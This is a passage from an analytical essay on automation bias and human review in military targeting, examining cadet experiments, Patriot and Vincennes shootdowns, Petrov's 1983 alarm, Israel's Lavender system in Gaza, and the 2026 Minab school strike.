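- West Point chooses its cadets, so they may have been better at such tasks before they had any training.

In the adjusted model, neither the practice score nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice. The first finding weakens the alternative explanation that the cadets' skill at the task, such as reading wing shapes, left them with less need of advice. The second weakens the training explanation, at least if the training works by teaching people about AI. However, the model tested only for a linear effect of AI background, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

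The experiment also tested cadets rather than commanders. The cadets were 22 years old on average and taking an introductory course in international relations. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Age and experience could make them more or less inclined to defer to AI.

Surveys of attitudes also suggest that officers are cautious about AI. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and also more worried about its dangers. Among cadets, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans was 6.9 percentage points smaller than the share who disagreed, while among civilians it was 26.6 points larger. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow have studied American cadets' attitudes to AI in future war, and Lushenko later ran an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise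 this work as showing that participants trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". It's reassuring that future officers believe in oversight, but this doesn't show that they would be good at it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) reports the largest experimental study of military personnel, which concerned decisions about strikes. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were tested with a close copy of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where collateral damage would be high.

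The project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines an experiment in which participants would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, above all when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

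The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The size matters because a difference of two percentage points in approvals would hardly affect a targeting cell, while a difference of thirty would change how it worked. According to a reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post, the detailed version showed three pieces of source data for each strike, and approvals were higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If the comment is accurate, the outcome of a review depends partly on who conducts it, whatever the source of the nomination.

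Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical writers assume automation bias in targeting so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. His objection has merit, because much of the evidence they rely on comes from other fields, while his participants were the kind of people the argument is about. He also notes that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings, and an air strike near civilians is among the riskiest.

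It is less clear whether the reluctance was a mistake. Preferring a human source counts as algorithm aversion only if the machine is at least as reliable. A soldier may have years of experience with intelligence officers and none with the AI system, so it seems reasonable to hesitate to kill people based on information from the less familiar source.

The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. The detail may have helped participants judge each target on its merits, and the abstract does describe "more thoughtful evaluations". Or it may have made the system look more credible, in which case people would approve more of its bad nominations as well as its good ones. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by planting an error in the detail and counting how many participants notice it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can make misplaced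 trust more likely when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Australian cadets and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Nearly half had taken a course in military ethics. Each played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon from 500 metres away. The participants watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse, and clicked to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

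In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person holding a gun or a phone walked past a member of the team. Some clips had correct or incorrect boxes and labels like those of an object-recognition system. The other clips had none.

Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted what they saw for themselves, and that ignoring AI may be as real a problem as relying on it too much. They also note that warning participants that the labels could be wrong may have led some to ignore the labels entirely.

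With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect of the labels. In the clearer version of the gun-or-phone clips, for example, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. The 95 per cent range for the odds of a correct decision, compared with the average across the label conditions, therefore runs from a fall of nearly 30 per cent to a more than threefold rise.

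The cadets' own judgment was also poor in the cabin clips. If the published estimates are read as an ordinary logit model, they imply that in an average clip with clearer footage, the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person held a rifle. When the person held a camera, they correctly held fire only about 29 per cent of the time, which means they usually shot. Correct labels didn't measurably help. This is a serious failure of human judgment that deference to a machine did not cause. If anything, the cadets would have done better to defer to the correct labels.

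### Preferring a human and catching an error

Distrusting a machine can't protect anyone by itself. In an invented example, approvers receive 100 nominations from human analysts and 100 from software, and ten in each batch are wrong. The approvers can't tell which ones are wrong, but they are wary of software, so they approve 80 per cent of the human nominations and only 60 per cent of the software's.

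These approvers are clearly averse to the algorithm, but in each batch they still approve six of its ten wrong nominations, and they reject 36 of its 90 right ones. Of the strikes they approve, 10 per cent are wrong, the same share as if nobody had reviewed the nominations. Their wariness means fewer strikes, and so fewer wrong ones, but it doesn't improve the selection. To improve it, they would have to reject a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the right ones.

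As Shereshevsky describes it, the main result of *Black Box Warfare* corresponds to the gap between 80 and 60 per cent. The result is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't defer more to machines than to people when they are free to decide whether to strike. It doesn't establish how many bad nominations from either source they would stop, and they might trust both too much.

The West Point study comes closer, because Kahn and colleagues knew which advice was wrong and the cadets could check it. But the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of it before they chose again. Real approvers can't count on that help. Skitka's students, who followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions they received, didn't give an answer first and were busy tracking a moving symbol. The experiments differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the cadets'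 low error rate entirely to answering first. Still, an approver who opens a folder with the nomination already in it is in a position more like the students'.

The cadets also had the evidence in front of them in every picture that counted toward the error rates. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder pictures, which completely hid one of the identifying features, because nobody could check the advice on them. That was a fair way to isolate automation bias, but an approver with a summary of a file often can't check the advice either, and the published error rates don't apply in that situation.

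These experiments don't measure omission errors, in which people miss what the machine didn't flag. Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't test for them because participants without a recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Dobos and colleagues showed some clips without labels, but nothing in those clips was labelled, so cadets had no reason to take a missing label as a sign that an object was harmless. An analyst whose software has labelled nine out of ten vehicles does have reason to think the tenth is harmless.

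### Ten pictures and a long shift

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, including the questions about attitudes, and the Australian cadets watched about four minutes of video. Neither study tested people at the end of a night shift spent approving targets, or after weeks of using a system that was almost always right. Earlier research suggests that people check a system less when it is consistently accurate, so deference may well grow with use. These experiments don't test that, because they were too short for participants to get used to the system, and in the aircraft study the advice was wrong about half the time.

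A more realistic experiment would be expensive. The cadets received wrong AI advice on roughly 258 of the easier pictures. If the system were right 99 times out of 100, researchers would need about 25,800 reviews to observe as many wrong recommendations. That would take around 143 hours of participants' time at 20 seconds per review, or 4,300 hours at ten minutes. An armed force could afford this because it already pays the people and has the software, but a university would struggle.

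Participants also decided alone, with no commander waiting for an answer and no enemy who might fire if they said no. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, pointing out that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The error would then come from senior officers, and a test of individual cadets would miss it. Another commenter on the Schneier on Security post wondered whether the Israeli participants were more careful because researchers were watching. That is possible. A soldier who distrusts a system may also approve its nominations because the unit expects a certain number. The aversion in the experiment is therefore compatible with press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza.

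An experiment that measures approvals per target also can't capture a change in the number of targets. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who identify one hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day, or 18,250 a year. If approvers distrusted the system enough to reject half of its nominations, they would still approve more than 9,000 strikes a year, over ninety times as many as the analysts could have proposed.

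## What do Patriot, the USS Vincennes and the 1983 Soviet alarm show?

Air defence crews worked with automated warnings for decades before any targeting cell used a language model, and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes in detail. These crews were under real threat and at the end of long watches, conditions that short experiments can't reproduce. They also had much less time to decide than most people who approve targets from a list.

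Writers on automation often cite the US Army's Patriot missile system as a case of too much trust in a machine, and the evidence supports that reading fairly well. It does not support their usual reading of the cruiser USS Vincennes as a case of too little trust. Their usual example of someone who trusted a machine the right amount is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov.

### The Tornado

Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

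Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired and killed both airmen.

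The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) says they had less than ten seconds. The RAF figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

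The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

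The Patriot crew checked the system's classification by querying the aircraft, and got no reply. This largely repeated evidence they already had, because the classification took the lack of an IFF reply into account. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

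### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired again. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they kept the launchers on standby. This in effect put a human back in the loop, because the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

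Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two accounts disagree about whether the radars were tracking a jet or nothing, and about whether anyone intended to fire. In both, a person gave an order before the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer approved the launch without knowing it, while in Central Command's, several people made the same mistake and became surer of it because they agreed.

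### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to intercept ballistic missiles, which left too little time for manual control. Because Patriot appeared to succeed, the Army came to believe that it could rely on automation. According to Hawley, the Army then cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

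Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned against this in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reached much the same conclusion. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

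US Patriot units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore 18 per cent of the engagements, although only one was engaged for every 20,500 sorties. An operator who watched thousands of friendly flights pass without incident could reasonably conclude that the system was reliable, but that experience would not help much in judging how far to trust the rare symbol that calls for a shot.

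Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley reports that the crews' training never covered this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills", and said the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

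This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it is hard to put most of the blame on the crews because they did what the Army had taught them to do.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

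The ship's combat system, AEGIS, tracked the airliner accurately, and its data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew came to believe it was descending to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that describes how the crew came to this mistaken belief.

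The mistake about the type of aircraft started with a reading on an instrument. The airliner was transmitting a Mode III IFF signal, which military aircraft can also send. Shortly after take-off, a sailor's IFF display also registered a Mode II signal with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The airliner wasn't sending the Mode II signal. The sailor had pointed the equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and its range setting didn't automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, so it may have picked up a different plane. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre disputed the F-14 label.

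Other facts seemed to fit. Iran also used Bandar Abbas as a military airfield and had flown F-14s from it that week, and American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The flight had left 27 minutes late and didn't answer the ship's radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the crew member responsible for passing on tactical information began incorrectly reporting that it was descending, and three others in the room supported him, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

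### Was it algorithm aversion?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case in which bias against automation caused harm. They write that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew didn't seem to recognise this.

The investigation supports only half of that. AEGIS did have the right altitude, but Crowe says it was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one wasn't an F-14. The crew therefore had no identification from the system to reject. They believed the plane was an F-14 because they accepted an instrument reading that probably belonged to another aircraft, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion.

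The altitude is better, though still weak, evidence for algorithm aversion. The correct figure was available and people acted on a false one, but nothing in Crowe's review suggests that anyone read the correct altitude and decided the computer was wrong, as aversion would require. They may have misread it, or heard a colleague say "descending" and not looked.

The display made either mistake easier to make. The large screen in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to work it out from changing numbers. Crowe recommended finding a way to display this, and putting the vital data where the captain and his assistants could see it without looking back and forth between screens.

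Crowe isn't a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the errors in his first public account, in which he said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. His later opinion that the altitude report probably wasn't decisive is convenient for the Navy. His criticism of the displays is easier to believe because they were the Navy's own equipment.

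Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weaker source than the investigation, says that the crew of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. If so, the available data allowed a better decision, at least for a crew that wasn't in the middle of a gunfight.

The crew probably expected an attack and interpreted ambiguous and mistaken reports to fit that expectation. That is a human failure, but it can be explained without assuming that the crew distrusted their computers.

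### Petrov

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm.

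Accounts of Petrov's reasoning depend largely on interviews he gave years later. He said he had learned to expect an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because they couldn't detect missiles still beyond the horizon. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty.

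Petrov's best reason to doubt the 1983 warning was independent of the warning system. He could compare the warning with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. Similar knowledge could have helped the Patriot crew, but their training had concentrated on generic threats. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria for identifying missiles should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

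We can learn very little from Petrov's success about how often human checks work. The chance of seeing one success in one attempt is just the probability that an officer in his position correctly dismisses a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, his case therefore rules out only probabilities below 5%.

An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, but disastrously wrong in a real attack. We would need to see how Petrov responded to both false alarms and real attacks to know whether he could tell them apart. People also remember this case because it ended well. Petrov was reporting a warning, and others would have decided whether to launch, so we don't know that a different report would have started a war.

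### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and AEGIS can both identify aircraft automatically, recommend targets for a human to engage, or fire without a human order. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught people to use these similar systems very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. But Navy practice favoured human decisions, and several qualified sailors would work to identify a single aircraft even when AEGIS could do it automatically. The Navy warned sailors in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might be faulty and that their training never ended. The Army's certification of crews was narrower. Hawley says it depended largely on completing set drills, and that the Army treated success in them as proof that a crew was ready for combat.

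The same Navy manual also told sailors that they must assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the right IFF reply. So the Navy taught its people to doubt the equipment but still to treat the lack of a correct reply as a reason to shoot, and under that rule their doubts would not protect an airliner.

The comparison can't show how much difference the two approaches made. There are few cases, the Vincennes was one of the first ships with AEGIS, and the manual that Kahn and colleagues quote came out three years after the ship shot down the airliner. Patriot crews were mostly looking for ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was fighting boats at close range. Nobody has compared the two services' error rates under similar conditions.

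Still, the cases suggest that training and displays affect which mistakes people make. Patriot gave the crew that shot down the Tornado a conclusion, which the Army had trained them to accept. AEGIS gave the Vincennes crew accurate numbers but left them to work out what the aircraft was doing, and they got it wrong. A display that offers a conclusion can lead people to repeat the machine's error, but showing them only data leaves more room for them to misinterpret it.

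The Army and Navy have both continued to make such mistakes. The Army changed Patriot's training and command arrangements after 2003, but Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a later operational test. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries AEGIS, shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under stress. Their strike group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier and had made its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen only hours before.

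## How much did human reviewers check in Gaza?

Israeli intelligence officers reviewing targets in Gaza usually had more time, at least in principle, than a Patriot crew that had about a minute to decide because it thought a missile was coming. Many of the people on the officers' lists were suspected low-ranking militants whom the air force would bomb at home, often at night, and a reviewer could have held a file for a day without being in danger as a result.

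How much these officers checked seems to have depended on the unit, the stage of the war and the rank of the suspect. Some spent hours on a target, while others, according to soldiers who spoke to journalists, confirmed only that the target was a man. The Israeli military denies that such a brief check was ever its policy.

### From a score to a nomination

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender deals with people. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, describes Gospel as software built on hundreds of prediction algorithms. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vetted the suggestions, and a senior officer put those that passed into a "target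 bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how Lavender probably works. In 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, starts with people whom the military already considers militants and uses no list of confirmed civilians. The algorithm identifies traits these people share, then scores the rest of the population by how closely they match.

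The traits reportedly include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Changing phones or addresses is poor evidence in a war, because people who flee change addresses and sometimes phones. On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Unless analysts corrected for this, fleeing would have made civilians look more like militants.

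Officers set the threshold score above which a person is nominated. Lowering it makes the list longer and usually less accurate. Suppose a system lists 20,000 people at a high threshold, and 1,000 of them are civilians, an error rate of 5 per cent. A lower threshold adds 17,000 people who look less like known militants, including 2,700 civilians. The error rate is now 10 per cent across all 37,000 names, but about 16 per cent among the added names. A reviewer who knows only the overall rate will underestimate the risk of error among the added names, which most need checking.

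### What the officers told +972 Magazine

The total of 37,000 and the 10 per cent error rate in that example match reported figures, but the rest is invented. Both figures come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets.

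Four of the six said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B., a senior officer, said this was the peak and that the number changed with the threshold. The figure counts the people the system listed, not the people Israel tried to kill.

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred listed people by hand and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample had 300 people, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points either way, so sampling error is a minor problem.

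The checkers' definition of a correct result matters more. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the checkers' definition was equally loose, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result. The sample also reflects one threshold, and B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The true error rate may therefore have been well above 10 per cent at times.

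Even at a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's civilians, so a system can correctly leave out 99.8 per cent of civilians and still produce a list on which one name in ten is wrong.

In Abraham's investigation, the figure of 20 seconds reads as one officer's estimate. B. said he spent that long on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The 20 seconds were also not the whole process, since an assessment of the likely civilian deaths was still to come.

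Other sources supported the substance of B.'s account. They told Abraham that for suspected junior militants, the only check on the identification was whether the target was male, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. An officer could check this by listening to a voice. This would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a man. According to B., the most common mistake was that a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

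### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces reject these claims. IDF (2024), a public statement with an update dated October 2026, describes a much longer procedure. An analyst independently examines the basis for any suggestion from the software, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then hears from other professionals, weighs the expected civilian harm of that particular attack, and decides whether to strike. According to the statement, neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" and adds that being in it isn't enough to make someone a target.

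The IDF went further in its response to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's talk, in which he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Even if Human Rights Watch is wrong that he was describing Lavender, he was describing a military tool that made this kind of prediction. The denial could still be accurate if the IDF had stopped using the tool by the time it replied.

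The claims about procedure are harder to dismiss, because a unit under pressure may not carry out the full review that a regulation requires. The IDF statement doesn't include review times, the share of suggestions that analysts rejected, or an audit of whether they followed the rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully assess the press reports either without access to the military's systems.

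### Three minutes to five hours

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They described a target centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock early in the war, and where vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military cut this to one when the war began.

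Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's investigation in a footnote to their West Point study. They write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

Dwoskin's article supports only part of this. The shortest vetting time she reports is nine times as long as B.'s, which is good evidence that not every review took 20 seconds. But one of her sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A soldier told her that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. She doesn't report what confidence levels commanders accepted. Abraham's article, which Kahn and colleagues doubt, has better evidence for that claim, because officers in it describe moving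 the threshold up and down.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on The New York Times' interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied between units. In some, officers confirmed a suspect only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing by Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

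Kingsley also gives some support to the military's description of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the newspaper about databases, one code-named Lavender, that held suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Six officers said some of the data was out of date. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) also listed faulty data and flawed algorithms as ways AI target selection can go wrong. A longer review wouldn't necessarily catch such errors.

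Almost all the soldiers in these reports are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Still, in all three investigations, some people described very light checks or none. This probably happened in some units early in the war, but we can't determine from the reports what share of strikes it covered.

### Too much trust, or orders to check little?

If B.'s account of his own reviews is accurate, he may have checked so little because he trusted the software too much, which would be automation bias. Or he may have been following the instructions of superiors who had decided that a brief check was enough. Either could lead to a 20-second review, so the length of the review doesn't show which explanation is correct.

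The best evidence would be the written instructions that reviewers received in late October 2023. If the instructions required an independent examination and reviewers skipped it, their own deference to the system becomes the more likely explanation. Abraham's sources say the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. The military says its rules required an independent examination, but its statement doesn't reproduce the instructions that units received at the time.

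Logs of review times would also help show whether staff checked less because they came to trust the system or because of an order. People usually come to trust a reliable system gradually, so growing trust might appear as a slow decline in review times, while an order might cause a sudden drop on the day it took effect. The interviews suggest that both played a part. Sources date the general approval to about two weeks into the war, but B. also said that staff checked more at first and stopped as the system kept "getting it right".

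Another test is whether reviewers checked human analysts' nominations more carefully than the software's. If a junior suspect got 20 seconds whoever had nominated him, reviewers weren't deferring to software in particular. One of Abraham's sources said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. That rule depends on the target's rank and would make sense to someone with no special faith in AI. The experiment in which Israeli personnel were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers also fits an explanation based on rank better than one based on deference to AI.

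The differences between units support the same conclusion. Individual soldiers vary in how much they trust a machine, but when one unit requires an overheard conversation and another accepts a database entry, the most likely reason is that their commanders set different standards.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the 20-second checks than it first seems. Fifty such checks take 17 minutes, although B. may have had other work to do on each target. If 100 of the target centre's 300 soldiers had been vetting around the clock, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about eight days. They also had buildings to vet, and half an hour might not have exposed a borrowed phone. But the army could have allowed longer reviews by striking more slowly. According to B., officers were instead under constant pressure to produce more targets.

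The reviewers also knew about the errors. Someone who correctly believes that a list is 90 per cent accurate understands how often the machine is wrong. They, or their superiors, have decided that one wrong name in ten is acceptable. Nobody can determine from accuracy figures whether that error rate is tolerable when bombing people's homes.

The evidence therefore suggests that orders were the main reason for the briefest checks, but it is not conclusive while the instructions remain unpublished. Trust in the machine also contributed. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Whoever approved the lists based on one sample may also have trusted Lavender too much, in which case the automation bias was higher up the chain of command. The soldiers who Dwoskin says attacked with no corroboration are a different case, because they may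 have been breaking the rules.

### The threshold and the permitted harm

If orders determined how much reviewers checked, the important decisions were where to set the threshold and how many bystanders a strike could kill. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars, officers often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, though the limit was sometimes five. The military acknowledges changing its rules of engagement after the attack but says they remained lawful.

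The limit on bystander deaths per strike can matter much more than the reviewer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on wrongly identified targets, a limit of 20 would permit up to 20,000 bystander deaths. A perfect reviewer who stopped all 100 mistaken strikes would save those 100 men and at most 2,000 people near them. Cutting the limit to five, without any reviewer, would lower the permitted bystander deaths by 15,000.

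These are upper limits, and the average strike killed far fewer people. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, while Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 dead in the first two months, including fighters. But the example shows why even a flawless identity check would not prevent most of the permitted harm.

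The limit also protects people only if the military correctly estimates how many are in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told The New York Times that officers routinely used a simple model, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level. If activity in a sector had fallen by three quarters, the model reduced its estimate of the residents in each building by three quarters. A house that once held 20 people would count as holding five, even if the family had since taken in 25 displaced relatives. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so they had almost no way to check how accurate the model was.

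People with very different views of the war agree that humans made these choices. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions about Israel's use of AI. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules". Several experts +972 Magazine consulted were much more critical of Israel, but they also blamed human decisions rather than the software.

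Those humans weren't always senior. The order of 7 October came from the top, but one of Abraham's sources said he had decided on his own initiative to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked suspects to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said it had made sense to him at the time and seemed like a serious decision only in retrospect.

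## Why did human review miss the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were inside. The school was much easier to check than a suspect in Gaza, where a reviewer had no quick way to find out whether the man had lent his phone to his brother. The school had a website, online maps labelled it as a school, and its playground was visible in commercial satellite images.

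American intelligence records still listed the building as a military site. Several people could have corrected the record over the years, and others could have caught the mistake in the days before the strike. It is not established that the Maven Smart System, or the language model Claude inside it, nominated the school. Unnamed officials make the more plausible claim that some staff relied on the software too much.

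### What is known about the strike

The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so most of what we know about the causes comes from anonymous officials. The pattern of damage is independent evidence. The Reuters analysis in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found only one cluster of strikes within 5 kilometres over three days, made up of the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Someone therefore probably aimed at the school building, believing it was something else.

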